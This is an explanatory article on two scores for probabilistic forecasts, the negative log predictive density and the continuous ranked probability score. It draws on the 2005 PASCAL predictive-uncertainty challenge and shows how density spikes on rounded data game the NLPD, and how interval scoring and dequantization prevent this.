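# Negative log predictive density and the continuous ranked probability score: two ways to score a predicted distribution

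## How do you score a forecast that is a whole distribution?

The negative log predictive density (NLPD) and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) are formulas for scoring forecasts of a number when each forecast is a probability distribution instead of a single best guess. Both compare the distribution with the value that later occurred, and a lower score is better. The NLPD depends only on the density that the forecast gave to that value, while the CRPS depends on the entire distribution.

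Meteorologists mostly use the CRPS, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call the field's most popular score for real-valued quantities. The NLPD is more common in machine learning. It was the main regression metric of a 2004–2005 contest that Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues (2006) describe in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge*. The organisers wanted to know whether learning algorithms could make good probabilistic predictions as well as good point predictions. Researchers still often judge regression methods by the NLPD, under the name negative log-likelihood, though Kelen, Jung and Benczur, in *Quantification vs. Reduction*, think they rely on it too much.

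### Density and probability

For example, a forecaster might predict tomorrow's noon temperature with a bell curve (a normal, or Gaussian, distribution) that has mean 15 °C and standard deviation 1 °C. The curve is the forecast's predictive density, $f$. Probabilities are areas under this curve, not its heights. The area between 14.5 and 15.5 °C is 0.383, so the forecaster gives a 38% chance to a temperature in that range. The total area is 1. The probability of exactly 15 °C is zero, even though the curve peaks there.

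Height times width gives a probability, which has no units, so the height is measured in probability per degree. At 15 °C the height is 0.399 per °C, so a sliver 0.01 °C wide around that point holds a probability of about 0.004. The height can exceed 1. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Continuous Random Variables*, give the example of a density equal to 3 everywhere between 0 and 1/3, which has an area of 3 × 1/3 = 1. A Gaussian temperature forecast with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C would have a peak of 3.99 per °C. *Evaluation of Predictive Uncertainty*, a tutorial for the software library Lightning UQ Box, wrongly gives the range of a Gaussian density as 0 to 1 and treats a value near 1 as near-certainty.

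The same forecast can also be described by its cumulative distribution function (CDF), $F(x)$, which is the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of $x$ or less. Here $F(15) = 0.5$ and $F(16) = 0.841$. Unlike density values, CDF values are probabilities, so they rise from 0 to 1 and never go higher. The density is the slope of the CDF, so either one determines the other.

### Scores that reward honesty

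Suppose the thermometer reads 16.2 °C at noon. That one reading can't show whether the bell curve was right, because it could be consistent with both a correct forecast and a poor one. An evaluator can apply a scoring rule, a formula $S(F, y)$ that turns the forecast $F$ and the outcome $y$ into a number, and average the scores over many days.

Whether the average means anything depends on the formula. If outcomes really follow a distribution $G$ with density $g$, a forecaster who reports $F$ has the expected score

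$$S(F, G) = \int S(F, y)\, g(y)\, dy.$$

The scoring rule is proper if $S(G, G) \le S(F, G)$ for every $F$ and $G$, so that nobody can expect to do better than by reporting the true distribution. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $F = G$. The same inequality covers a forecaster's private beliefs: someone who sincerely believes $G$ will expect the best score from reporting $G$. (Some of the literature treats scores as rewards and flips every sign. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, do so.)

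The linear score, $-f(y)$, looks sensible but fails this test. It rewards a forecast for putting a high density on what happens, and the minus sign keeps lower scores better. Suppose the bell curve above is exactly right. Reporting it gives an expected score of −0.282. Suppose the forecaster instead reports that the temperature will certainly fall between 14.5 and 15.5 °C, with a flat density of 1 per °C over that range. The outcome lands inside the range 38.3% of the time and scores −1; otherwise the score is 0. The expected score is −0.383, which is better than the honest forecast's, even though the temperature will fall outside the range on most days.

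Narrowing the range further improves the score, towards a limit of −0.399. The expected linear score is minus the integral of $f(y)g(y)$, which is minus the average height of the true density $g$, weighted by the reported density $f$. A forecaster therefore does best by putting all the probability where $g$ is highest. Robert Winkler made this point in 1969, and *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) still uses the raw density as its example of an improper score.

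The failure also occurs on real data. Gneiting and Raftery used 16,015 records of 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure over the North American Pacific Northwest, each consisting of five runs of a weather model and the pressure that followed. They turned each set of runs into a normal distribution centred on the runs' average, with a standard deviation equal to $r$ times the spread of the five, and found the $r$ that gave the best score under each scoring rule. The average of the runs had a typical error of 3.30 millibars, but the typical spread was only 2.13, so a sensible $r$ had to be above 1. The best $r$ was above 1 for all four proper scores in the comparison, ranging from 1.62 for the CRPS to 2.41 for the log score defined below. For the linear score it was 0.05, which gives a standard deviation of about a tenth of a millibar for forecasts that typically missed by more than three.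 It was 0.02 for another improper rule, which counts the probability within one millibar of the outcome and which meteorologists had used to assess forecasts.

A proper score has to weigh both calibration and sharpness, which Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) distinguish in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. Calibration is statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since a forecaster who issues the historical spread of temperatures for the date every year can be well calibrated but nearly useless. The aim is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

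### The log score and the NLPD

The linear score needs only a small repair. Take the logarithm of the density first:

$$\text{log score} = -\ln f(y).$$

The NLPD is the average log score over a test set of $N$ cases,

$$\text{NLPD} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln f_i(y_i),$$

where $f_i$ is the density forecast for case $i$ and $y_i$ is what happened. As Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) note in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, this is the test log-likelihood per case with its sign reversed, so papers that report one are implicitly reporting the other. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

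For a Gaussian forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The first term penalizes the forecast's width and doesn't depend on the outcome. The second penalizes the square of the error, measured in the forecast's standard deviations. With $\sigma$ = 1 °C, the first term is 0.919. An outcome of exactly 15 °C scores 0.919, 16 °C scores 1.419, and 18 °C scores 5.419.

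If the forecast is correct, the average of $(y-\mu)^2$ is $\sigma^2$, so the second term averages ½ whatever $\sigma$ is. A correct Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$ thus has an expected NLPD of 0.919 + 0.5 = 1.419 nats. A perfect forecaster averages this score rather than zero because knowing the temperature's distribution still leaves the temperature uncertain.

Here is what happens when the forecaster gets the mean right but reports various standard deviations, while the true one stays at 1 °C:

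| Reported standard deviation | Expected linear score | Expected log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | −0.397 | 48.6 |
| 0.5 °C | −0.357 | 2.23 |
| 1 °C (true) | −0.282 | 1.42 |
| 2 °C | −0.178 | 1.74 |

The linear score keeps improving as forecasters claim more certainty than they have, whereas the log score is best when the forecast matches the true distribution and gets worse if it is too narrow or too wide. The flat forecast from 14.5 to 15.5 °C, which beat the honest forecast under the linear score, has an infinite expected log score because it gives zero density to outcomes that occur 62% of the time, and minus the logarithm of zero is infinite.

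The log score also rewards sharpness among calibrated forecasters. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, each day's outcome comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean varies from day to day with standard deviation 1. One forecaster knows each day's mean. Another always issues the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both forecasters pass a standard check of calibration, which looks at where the outcomes fall within the forecast distributions. By the formula above, the expected log score is 1.42 for the first forecaster and 1.77 for the second.

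### Why the log score is strictly proper

The table only tries a few Gaussians. The general proof is short, and it also says how much a wrong forecast costs. Subtract the expected log score of the truth from that of any other forecast:

$$S(F,G) - S(G,G) = -\int g \ln f \, dy + \int g \ln g \, dy = \int g(y) \ln\frac{g(y)}{f(y)}\, dy.$$

The last integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $G$ to $F$, a standard measure in information theory of how badly one distribution stands in for another. To see that it can't be negative, use the fact that $\ln u \le u - 1$ for every positive $u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Setting $u = f/g$ gives $\ln(g/f) \ge 1 - f/g$. Multiply by $g$ and integrate wherever $g$ is positive:

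$$\int g \ln\frac{g}{f}\, dy \;\ge\; \int_{g>0} (g - f)\, dy \;=\; 1 - \int_{g>0} f\, dy \;\ge\; 0.$$

The final step holds because no forecast assigns a total probability greater than 1 to any region. Both inequalities are equalities only if $f$ equals $g$, except perhaps at isolated points that carry no probability. So the log score is strictly proper, at least among distributions that have a density and for which the expected score of the truth is finite.

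A forecaster's expected NLPD is therefore the sum of $S(G,G)$, the entropy of the true distribution, and the divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from that distribution. The entropy is the same for every forecaster. Doubling the standard deviation in the table adds 0.32 nats per case to the expected NLPD, and halving it adds 0.81. In practice nobody knows the entropy, but it cancels when two forecasters are scored on the same cases, so the difference between their NLPDs estimates the difference between their divergences.

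The average score on a test set is only an estimate of the expected score. Deshpande and colleagues note that it converges to the expected score if the test cases are independent draws from the true distribution and the expected score is finite, and they recommend reporting a margin of two standard errors. For the correct Gaussian, individual log scores have a standard deviation of 0.71 nats, so with 100 test cases the margin is about ±0.14 nats, nearly half the penalty for doubling the forecast's standard deviation.

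### What the units do

A density is a probability per unit of the outcome, so the NLPD depends on the unit. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit makes the bell curve 1.8 times as wide. Its area must still be 1, so its height falls by a factor of 1.8 everywhere and each log score rises by ln 1.8 = 0.588. The perfect forecaster's score rises from 1.419 to 2.007. Every other forecaster's score rises by the same amount, so the ranking and the gaps between scores don't change.

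Rescaling the outcomes can also lower the score. Machine-learning researchers often divide outcomes by their standard deviation before fitting a model. If temperatures over the year have a standard deviation of 8 °C, this lowers every log score by ln 8 = 2.079, and the perfect forecaster's score falls from 1.419 to −0.660. A negative NLPD is therefore normal, and means that the densities at the outcomes were typically above 1 in the units the researcher chose.

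Nonlinear transformations, such as predicting the logarithm of a price, behave almost the same way. The shift differs from case to case, but it depends only on the outcome, so it adds the same amount to every forecaster's average score. For this reason, Waghmare and Ziegel call scoring rules strongly equivalent if they differ only by a function of the outcome.

The zero point of NLPD is arbitrary, so a lone value of, say, 0.3 means very little, and "20% lower NLPD" is meaningless. Differences on the same test set are meaningful. If one forecaster's NLPD is 0.1 nats lower than another's, the densities it gave the outcomes were about 10% higher in the geometric mean. Some benchmarks subtract the NLPD of a trivial forecaster that always predicts a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the training data. The subtraction cancels the units.

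Strict propriety guarantees that a forecaster who reports the true distribution gets the best expected score. It doesn't determine how imperfect forecasters rank against each other, and all real forecasters are imperfect. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The CRPS, the main alternative to the NLPD, is also strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, but it scores the forecast's CDF by its squared distance from a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome.

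## What happened when the PASCAL challenge scored forecasts by NLPD?

Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela, Carl Edward Rasmussen, Fabian Sinz, Olivier Bousquet and Bernhard Schölkopf organised the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge for PASCAL (Pattern Analysis, Statistical Modelling and Computational Learning), a European research network. Entrants presented their methods in Southampton in April 2005, at a workshop that also hosted contests on recognising objects in images and on textual entailment (whether one piece of text follows from another). The proceedings, *Machine Learning Challenges* (Quinonero Candela, Dagan and colleagues, 2006), contain 25 papers selected from about 50 submissions to the three contests.

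The organisers cared about uncertainty because decisions depend on it. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* gives the example of a surgeon who knows how traumatic an operation can be and will operate only if the evidence of cancer is strong enough. A diagnosis is little help to this surgeon without an estimate of how likely it is to be right.

### The tasks and the two measures

There were two classification tasks and three regression tasks. Entrants got almost no information about where the data came from, apart from the names of the data sets. The regression tasks were:

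- Stereopsis, with four inputs and 500 test cases. The target was the depth of an object seen by two cameras.
- Gaze, with twelve inputs and only 450 training cases. The targets were whole numbers between 122 and 1000.
- Outaouais, with 37 inputs and about 29,000 training cases.

Entrants could describe each regression forecast by its quantiles. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below, which is 40% for the 40% quantile. If the probability between neighbouring quantiles is spread evenly over the gap, the quantiles determine a density. If the 40% quantile is 219.9 and the 50% quantile is 220.1, the gap holds a probability of 0.1 and has a width of 0.2, so the density there is 0.5. Entrants chose which quantiles to report, so they could make the density as detailed as they liked.

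The organisers also computed the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the mean of the submitted distribution and the outcome. Murray and Snelson, in *A Pragmatic Bayesian Approach to Predictive Uncertainty*, point out that reporting one's beliefs honestly minimizes both the expected MSE and the expected NLPD. Yet their own entry to the Stereopsis task had the best NLPD by a wide margin and the worst MSE of all.

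### A forecast with ten peaks

Iain Murray and Edward Snelson, then at University College London, began by plotting the data. The Stereopsis inputs fell into ten separate branches, and the targets fell into ten matching clusters. The test inputs, which entrants could see without the test targets, seemed to follow the same pattern. Murray and Snelson decided to build the clusters into their model.

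They used a mixture of experts, which combines several models that each specialise in part of the data:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} p(k \mid x)\; p_k(y \mid x).$$

Here $p_k(y \mid x)$ is the density that expert $k$ predicts for the target, assuming the case belongs to cluster $k$. The weight $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability that it does, given the inputs $x$. A neural network with one layer of 15 units computed the weights, and each of the ten experts was another network of the same size.

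Each cluster had few training points, so a network tuned to fit them as closely as possible could easily have learned their noise. Murray and Snelson instead averaged the predictions of many plausible settings of each network, which they drew with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from complicated distributions. As a shortcut, they treated the cluster of every training point as known. They had first tried a single network for the whole data set, and also Gaussian processes, another flexible regression method, but the error bars looked too wide, and the mixture got a better NLPD on the validation data.

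The resulting forecasts had ten peaks, one for each expert. A typical forecast had a tall, sharp peak near 220. The experts for distant clusters contributed lower, broader peaks because the test inputs were far from their training data. In this forecast, and in most of the other test forecasts, the mean didn't fall on any of the peaks.

Murray and Snelson attribute both results to the probability they left on the less likely clusters. It protected their score whenever the weights favoured the wrong expert, and they say that relying on one expert would have risked "an arbitrarily bad NLPD score". But it also pulled the mean away from the favoured peak.

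For example, suppose there are two Gaussian clusters, centred at 205 and 220, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A cautious forecaster puts 90% of the probability on the cluster at 220 and 10% on the one at 205, while a bold forecaster puts everything on 220. If the case belongs to the cluster at 220, the cautious forecaster's log score is worse by −ln 0.9, or about 0.1 nats. But the mean of the cautious forecast is 218.5, so its average squared error is 2.5, compared with 0.25 for the bold forecast. If the case belongs to the cluster at 205, the cautious forecaster's log score is 2.3 nats worse than if they had put everything on 205, and the bold forecaster's is about 450 nats worse.

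This doesn't quite explain the last place on MSE. If the 10% doubt is justified, the mean is still the best single number to report, even though the target will almost never be near it. So the trouble must lie in how much doubt there was. In the two-cluster example, let $w$ be the weight on the less likely cluster, $p$ the fraction of cases that really belong to it, and $d$ the distance between the clusters. Compared with always reporting the centre of the favoured cluster, reporting the mean changes the expected squared error by

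$$d^2\left[(1-p)w^2 + p(1-w)^2 - p\right] = d^2\, w\,(w - 2p).$$

The mean is therefore the worse choice whenever the forecaster's doubt is more than twice what it should be. Stereopsis warranted very little doubt, since another team used a few simple thresholds to choose the right cluster for 499 of the 500 test cases. At that error rate, the mean would be the worse choice if the forecaster put a weight of more than 0.4% on the wrong cluster, but even a weight of 1% would add only about 0.01 nats to the NLPD.

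Murray and Snelson's weights were probably too cautious in this sense, which barely affects the NLPD. They say that small changes in the weights can have a large effect on the mean, and that committing to one cluster per case would most likely have improved their MSE a lot. Someone who wanted a single depth from their forecasts could also have used the location of the tallest peak, so their last place by MSE makes the forecasts look less useful than they were.

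A more serious reservation about the win concerns the data. Researchers had attached a light to a robot arm, moved the arm around in a series of planes at different depths, and recorded where the light appeared in the two camera images. These planes produced the ten clusters. Measuring depth with stereo cameras would require good predictions for the whole range, including the gaps between the planes, where Murray and Snelson's forecasts had very little density. The small amount there came from the way they had joined up the experts' quantiles.

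They admit that they "exploited an artificial cluster structure" and that one shouldn't necessarily do this in real work. They also expected their model to do poorly on inputs from a different distribution. For future contests, they suggested drawing the test cases from a different distribution than the training cases, or telling entrants how the data arose. A different scoring rule would not have fixed this, because the test targets lay in the same ten planes and an entrant who knew that would have done better under any sensible score.

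### First, second and last

Jukka Kohonen and Jukka Suomela of the University of Helsinki entered all three regression tasks. They came first on Outaouais, second on Gaze and last on Stereopsis (Kohonen and Suomela, 2005, *Lessons Learned in the Challenge*).

The team that used thresholds guessed from the data set's name and the regular pattern in the inputs that somebody had moved a calibration target through a grid in front of two cameras. They reduced the four inputs to one number, used nine thresholds to assign each case to one of ten distances, and fitted a smooth surface within each group. Every validation case landed in the right group by a large margin, so they assumed that the grouping was always right. They submitted a single Gaussian for each case, with a width that reflected only the small errors within a group. One of the 500 test cases went into the wrong group, which produced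 a huge NLPD.

This ranking is defensible even though 499 of the 500 forecasts were good, because the Gaussians assigned almost no probability to an error as large as the one that occurred. Kohonen and Suomela call their trust in the grouping a "fatal mistake". Murray and Snelson had worked with the same ten clusters and avoided the mistake by leaving some probability on each.

Kohonen and Suomela used only two of the twelve inputs in the Gaze dataset, because the others showed no clear relationship with the target. They combined these two into one number and made point forecasts by local linear regression, which fits a line to the training points near each new case. They put a Gaussian around each forecast, with a variance equal to the average squared error on the training data. Because the targets were whole numbers, they then replaced the central part of the Gaussian with very tall, narrow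 spikes of density at the integers. The spikes added no information about a target's likely value except that it would be an integer.

Their winning method for Outaouais did not use an elaborate model. They noticed that forecasts based on very few similar training cases did better than forecasts based on many, and that similar cases often agreed exactly on a surprising number of inputs. They wrote a program to investigate this and found 23 inputs that divided the data into about 3,500 groups, typically of 13 or 14 cases. Each group looked like a time series, in which one of the other inputs behaved like the time of measurement and the target usually changed slowly as that input increased.

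To forecast a test case, they started with the target of the training case in the same group that was closest in time. The 29,000 training cases were enough to estimate directly how far the target might have moved between the two measurements. They paired training cases from the same group, sorted the pairs by the time between measurements, and recorded how much the targets differed. This produced 27 empirical distributions of differences, 13 of which were mirror images of others. The forecast was the distribution for the appropriate time gap, shifted by the starting target.

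These distributions were far from Gaussian. Their kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variance comes from rare large deviations, ranged from 6 to 22, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. The target was usually very close to its neighbour's value but occasionally far from it.

Kohonen and Suomela's NLPD was −0.88 and the runner-up's was −0.65, so the geometric mean of the densities they assigned to the outcomes was about 26% higher. Yet their MSE was 0.056, worse than the 0.038 that some competitors achieved. If two forecasters with these MSEs each issued Gaussians with a constant width that matched their own errors, the less accurate one's NLPD would be higher by ½ ln(0.056/0.038), or 0.19 nats. Kohonen and Suomela instead beat every competitor by at least 0.23 nats, so their description of the uncertainty more than made up for their weaker point forecasts. The organisers had wanted to measure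 this kind of skill, which MSE alone does not capture.

The win has a weakness similar to Murray and Snelson's, though. Almost all of the 3,500 groups contained both training and test cases, so an entrant could usually forecast a test case from another measurement in the same series. In a real application, that other measurement might not exist. Kohonen and Suomela ask in their slides whether they modelled the phenomenon or abused the data set.

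### The winners' case against the NLPD

Kohonen and Suomela want a contest's scoring rule to encourage experts to work seriously on finding a good method, and to produce a final score that reflects how good the method is. They consider propriety "good but not enough", because an organiser can't use it to determine which of the many proper scoring rules will identify the methods that work best in practice.

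Their Gaze entry illustrates the problem with incentives. Their work on the spikes raised the predicted density at the targets but did not improve the gaze predictions in any way a user would notice. The spikes were not dishonest, since the targets really were integers.

Kohonen and Suomela traced the trouble to two properties of the NLPD. It is local, meaning that it depends only on the density at the outcome, so probability placed nearby doesn't improve the score. It also has no best possible value, because a density can be arbitrarily high. The CRPS accounts for distance and can't fall below zero, which is the score of a forecast that puts all its probability on the outcome. They proposed that future challenges use the CRPS instead of the NLPD or alongside it.

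They also had a practical argument. Many methods produce a forecast as a finite sample, such as 50 simulated values of tomorrow's temperature. Taken literally, this is a distribution with all its probability on those 50 values. The NLPD is meaningless for such a forecast, so entrants have to convert the sample into a density first, with some arbitrary choices about smoothing. The CRPS works on the sample directly, and gives about the same score as for the corresponding set of quantiles.

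The proposal is more credible because it came from a team that had earned a first and a second place under the NLPD. But the choice of score did not cause all of the challenge's problems. The CRPS would have given almost no advantage to spikes on integers and would have limited the penalty for one badly predicted case. It would not have solved the problems with the robot arm's ten planes or with test cases that shared a time series with training cases.

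### The 2006 contest

The next contest of this kind kept the log score. Its organiser, Gavin Cawley, had entered all three PASCAL regression tasks with a method that predicts both a mean and a variance for each case. *Estimating Predictive Variances with Kernel Ridge Regression* (Cawley, Talbot and Chapelle, 2006) describes the method. A model's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small, so variances estimated from them are too low. The method removes this bias by measuring the error on each training case with a model fitted to all the others.

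Cawley's contest, held at the 2006 World Congress on Computational Intelligence, was about environmental modelling. Environmental data are a demanding test for probabilistic forecasts. Cawley, Janacek and colleagues (2007) note in *Predictive uncertainty in environmental modelling* that such data are often very noisy, that the amount of noise can vary with the inputs, and that the noise need not be Gaussian. Entrants could attempt up to four regression problems. Bagnall, Whittley and colleagues (2006), in *Variance Stabilizing Regression Ensembles for Environmental Models*, entered with linear models fitted to transformed data rather than a more complex nonlinear method.

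John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, was sceptical of the scoring when he announced the contest in *Prediction Competitions*, a post on his blog. He objected that log loss can be infinite "and hence is never convergent", and that this and the smaller test sets made the winner more dependent on luck than in a contest Isabelle Guyon was running at the same time. Guyon's entrants classified cases and predicted their own error rate. One wrong classification could do only limited harm, and her test sets had at least 17,000 cases. Cawley's data consisted of one synthetic set and three "real" ones related to atmospheric prediction, with test sets of 1,000 to 7,000 cases.

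The average log score does converge for Gaussian forecasts of outcomes with finite variance, so "never" is too strong. For a forecaster who issues correct Gaussians, two standard errors come to about 0.045 nats with 1,000 test cases and 0.017 with 7,000. That is precise enough to separate forecasters who differ as much as the top two on Outaouais did.

Langford's worry applies to forecasters who are usually right but occasionally far too confident. If they give zero density to something that can happen, a larger test set is more likely to include a case that ruins their score. With a small test set, they may avoid such a case and even win. Kohonen and Suomela's Stereopsis entry had misplaced no cases in its validation data.

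## How can a forecaster game the NLPD?

Kohonen and Suomela's spikes on the integers worked because the Gaze targets could only be integers. The same trick works on most real data, since instruments and record-keepers round. A forecaster can put a little probability into spikes at the values the records can contain. A spike's height is its probability divided by its width, so the forecaster can make the density at those values as high as they like by narrowing the spikes, without using more probability.

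### A worked example

Suppose the noon temperature's departure from its seasonal average follows a normal distribution with mean 0 °C and standard deviation 1 °C, and the weather station rounds it to one decimal place. An honest forecaster who issues that distribution every day has an expected NLPD of 1.42 nats. Rounding barely changes this score.

A forecaster with no better information can get a much better score in four steps:

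1. List the 61 values from −3.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.1. They will cover 99.8% of the recorded outcomes.
2. Shrink the honest curve to 90% of its height, which frees 10% of the probability.
3. Divide the 10% equally among the 61 values, so that each gets 0.00164.
4. Spread each share over an interval 10⁻⁶ °C wide, centred on its value. The height of each spike is 0.00164/10⁻⁶, or about 1,639 per °C.

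If the station records 1.2 °C, the honest forecast has a density of 0.194 there and a log score of 1.64. The gamed forecast has a density of about 1,639, so its log score is −7.40, and this score is practically the same at all 61 values. On the 0.2% of days when the reading is not one of those values, the gamed forecast scores 0.105 nats worse than the honest one, because its density is 10% lower. The gamed forecast's average log score over all days is about −7.4.

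The score improves further as the spikes get narrower:

| Width of each spike | Density added at each of the 61 values | Expected NLPD (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No spikes (honest forecast) | 0 | 1.42 |
| 0.01 °C | 0.164 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 °C | 1.64 | −0.62 |
| 10⁻⁶ °C | 1,639 | −7.4 |
| 10⁻⁹ °C | 1.6 million | −14.3 |

Once the spikes are much higher than the rest of the curve, making them ten times narrower improves the NLPD by another 2.30 nats (the natural logarithm of 10). That is ten times the margin by which Kohonen and Suomela won the Outaouais task, but the forecaster has learned nothing about tomorrow's temperature. For anyone who uses the probabilities, the gamed forecast is slightly worse than the honest one. For example, it gives a 16.5% chance of a temperature more than 1.05 °C above average, when the true chance is 14.7%.

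The gamed forecast would even beat a forecaster who foresaw every recorded value and issued a Gaussian centred exactly on it, with a standard deviation of 0.001 °C. That forecaster would score −5.99, which is worse than the −7.4 of someone who knows only the climate and how the values are rounded.

The forecaster doesn't need to put 10% of the probability in spikes either. A spike's height depends on the ratio of its probability to its width, so 0.1% of the probability in spikes 10⁻⁸ °C wide gives the same density as 10% in spikes 10⁻⁶ °C wide. With only 0.1% in the spikes, they worsen the score by just 0.001 nats on days when the outcome misses all of them.

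This works even if the outcomes aren't all rounded, as long as one exact value recurs. If a rain gauge records exactly zero on 30% of days, a forecaster can put a spike at zero, and each tenfold narrowing of the spike eventually lowers the average NLPD by 0.3 × 2.30 = 0.69 nats per day. The gain has no limit as long as some exact value has a positive probability.

### Who found it

A forecaster can make the test log-likelihood of discrete data arbitrarily large by concentrating probability in tiny intervals. Deshpande and colleagues credit two chapters from the PASCAL proceedings with showing this: the organisers' *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* and a chapter by Kohonen and Suomela.

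The same problem arises in image modelling. A digital image typically stores each pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, but many image models predict a continuous density. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) warn in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that this mismatch can produce arbitrarily high likelihoods "even on test data".

A flexible model can always get a very high likelihood on its training data by placing a spike on each training value. If outcomes never repeated, new values would miss the spikes and the model would score poorly on test data. But when outcomes are rounded, the test values fall exactly where the training values did, so a held-out test set doesn't reveal the overfitting.

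A forecaster can also game the NLPD unintentionally. Researchers often train models by minimizing it, and this can produce the spikes in a sufficiently flexible model. *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* (2020) illustrates the problem with pictures of a density model at successive stages of training on discrete data. A related problem occurs when statisticians fit models, because the likelihood can grow without limit as certain parameters change. *Understanding and Addressing the Unbounded “Likelihood” Problem* (Liu, Wu and Meeker, 2015) attributes this to using a density in place of a probability, even though all measurements are rounded or grouped in practice.

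### Why strict propriety doesn't prevent it

The proof that no forecast can beat the true distribution assumes that the outcomes have a density $g$. Deshpande and colleagues make the same assumption when they relate the test log-likelihood to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unrounded temperatures have a density, but rounding puts all their probability on separate points, so rounded temperatures don't have one.

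For rounded outcomes, the expected log score is a sum over the possible recorded values $v$:

$$-\sum_v P(v)\,\ln f(v),$$

where $P(v)$ is the probability that the station records $v$. This sum depends on the forecast density only at the recorded values. The one constraint on the density is that its total area must be 1, which places no limit on its height at a set of isolated points. The forecaster can therefore raise every $f(v)$ at once.

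When the outcomes have a density, raising $f$ in one place improves the score only for outcomes that fall there, and few fall within a narrow spike. If the station reported unrounded temperatures, the forecast with spikes 10⁻⁶ °C wide would have an expected score of about 1.52, compared with 1.42 for the honest forecast.

The differential entropy of the true distribution is normally a lower bound on the expected score, but Theis and colleagues point out that it is minus infinity for a discrete distribution. There is therefore no best score, and a forecast with narrower spikes can improve on any forecast with a density.

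A forecaster can game the NLPD without moving any probability. They can take their honest density curve and change its height to a million at only the 61 recorded values. Single points have no area, so every probability the forecast assigns stays the same, but the log score at each of those values becomes −13.8. Two densities can therefore describe the same distribution and get completely different NLPDs, which means that on data with repeated values, the NLPD isn't really a score of the distribution.

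### Is it cheating?

The spikes reflect the fact that the station records temperatures to one decimal. A forecaster who fully accounted for the rounding would go further than the gamed forecast and put all the probability on the recorded values, in proportion to how often each occurs. That is the true distribution of the records, but it has no density, so the forecaster can only approximate it with narrow spikes. Narrower spikes approximate it better, and in this sense the NLPD does reward honesty.

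The NLPD rewards knowledge of this fact without limit. Suppose several forecasters put all their probability in spikes of width $w$ on the possible recorded values. Each forecaster's NLPD is then the average of −ln(probability given to the recorded value), plus ln $w$. If they all use the same width, ln $w$ cancels and the ranking depends on how well they predict the temperature. If they choose their own widths, a poor forecaster can overtake a good one by using much narrower spikes.

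Narrow peaks aren't suspicious in themselves. The peaks that Murray and Snelson submitted for Stereopsis varied from case to case with the model's prediction of the target, and their widths reflected the noise within a cluster and the uncertainty of the fitted networks. The spikes in the temperature example are in the same places every day, and the forecaster can give them any width.

A contest could ban such spikes, but its organisers would then have to judge which peaks reflect real knowledge. It is easier to change the score or the data so that the spikes give no advantage.

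### Scoring the rounding interval

A recorded value of 1.2 °C means that the temperature was between 1.15 and 1.25 °C. The evaluator can score the probability that the forecast gave to that interval. If the data are rounded to the nearest multiple of $h$, the score is

$$-\ln\left[F(y + h/2) - F(y - h/2)\right].$$

Liu and colleagues call the version of this used for fitting models the "correct likelihood", and treat the ordinary density as an approximation to it. When a density is nearly flat across the interval, the interval's probability is about $h f(y)$, so the score is about $-\ln f(y) - \ln h$. As *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the width $h$ then adds only a constant, which doesn't affect comparisons. Smooth forecasts therefore keep the ranking they had under the NLPD. The approximation fails for spikes, because the density at the recorded value is very different from the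 density in the rest of the interval.

In the example, the honest forecast gives the interval around 1.2 °C a probability of 1.942%. The gamed forecast gives it 90% of that plus the spike's 0.164%, for a total of 1.912%. The spike raises the density at 1.2 °C by a factor of more than 8,000, but the probability of the interval is lower than in the honest forecast.

Averaged over all outcomes, the honest forecast scores 3.72 nats and the gamed forecast 3.73. (Both numbers are higher than the NLPD because $-\ln 0.1$ is 2.30.) The gamed forecast is 0.011 nats worse because it moves some probability from common temperatures to rare ones. Making the spikes narrower doesn't change the score, since they hold the same probability and stay inside the same intervals.

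Interval scoring also restores the guarantee of strict propriety for the probabilities of the intervals. Unlike the NLPD, the score can't fall below 0, because no probability exceeds 1. A forecaster scores 0 by assigning probability 1 to the correct interval. Theis and colleagues interpret the score, with base-2 logarithms, as the average number of bits needed to store each outcome with a lossless code built from the forecast. The honest forecast's score of 3.72 nats equals 5.37 bits per temperature.

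The drawback is that the evaluator has to know how the data were rounded. Liu and colleagues say that one can usually infer this from the data, but otherwise the evaluator must choose a width. If the width is too small, forecasters can still partly exploit the rounding. For example, if the evaluator assumed rounding to 0.01 °C when the station rounded to 0.1 °C, the gamed forecast would beat the honest one by 0.50 nats, and a forecaster who put all the probability into spikes would gain 2.30 nats. If the width is too large, the score discards real information, because forecasts that differ only within an interval get the same score. Records can also mix several kinds of rounding, for example when some observers report whole degrees and others report tenths.

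### Adding noise to the targets

Another way to fix the rounding problem is to add a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 to each recorded temperature before computing the NLPD. The noisy outcomes have a density, so the NLPD is strictly proper again. This is called dequantization, and *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) describes it as standard practice for image models.

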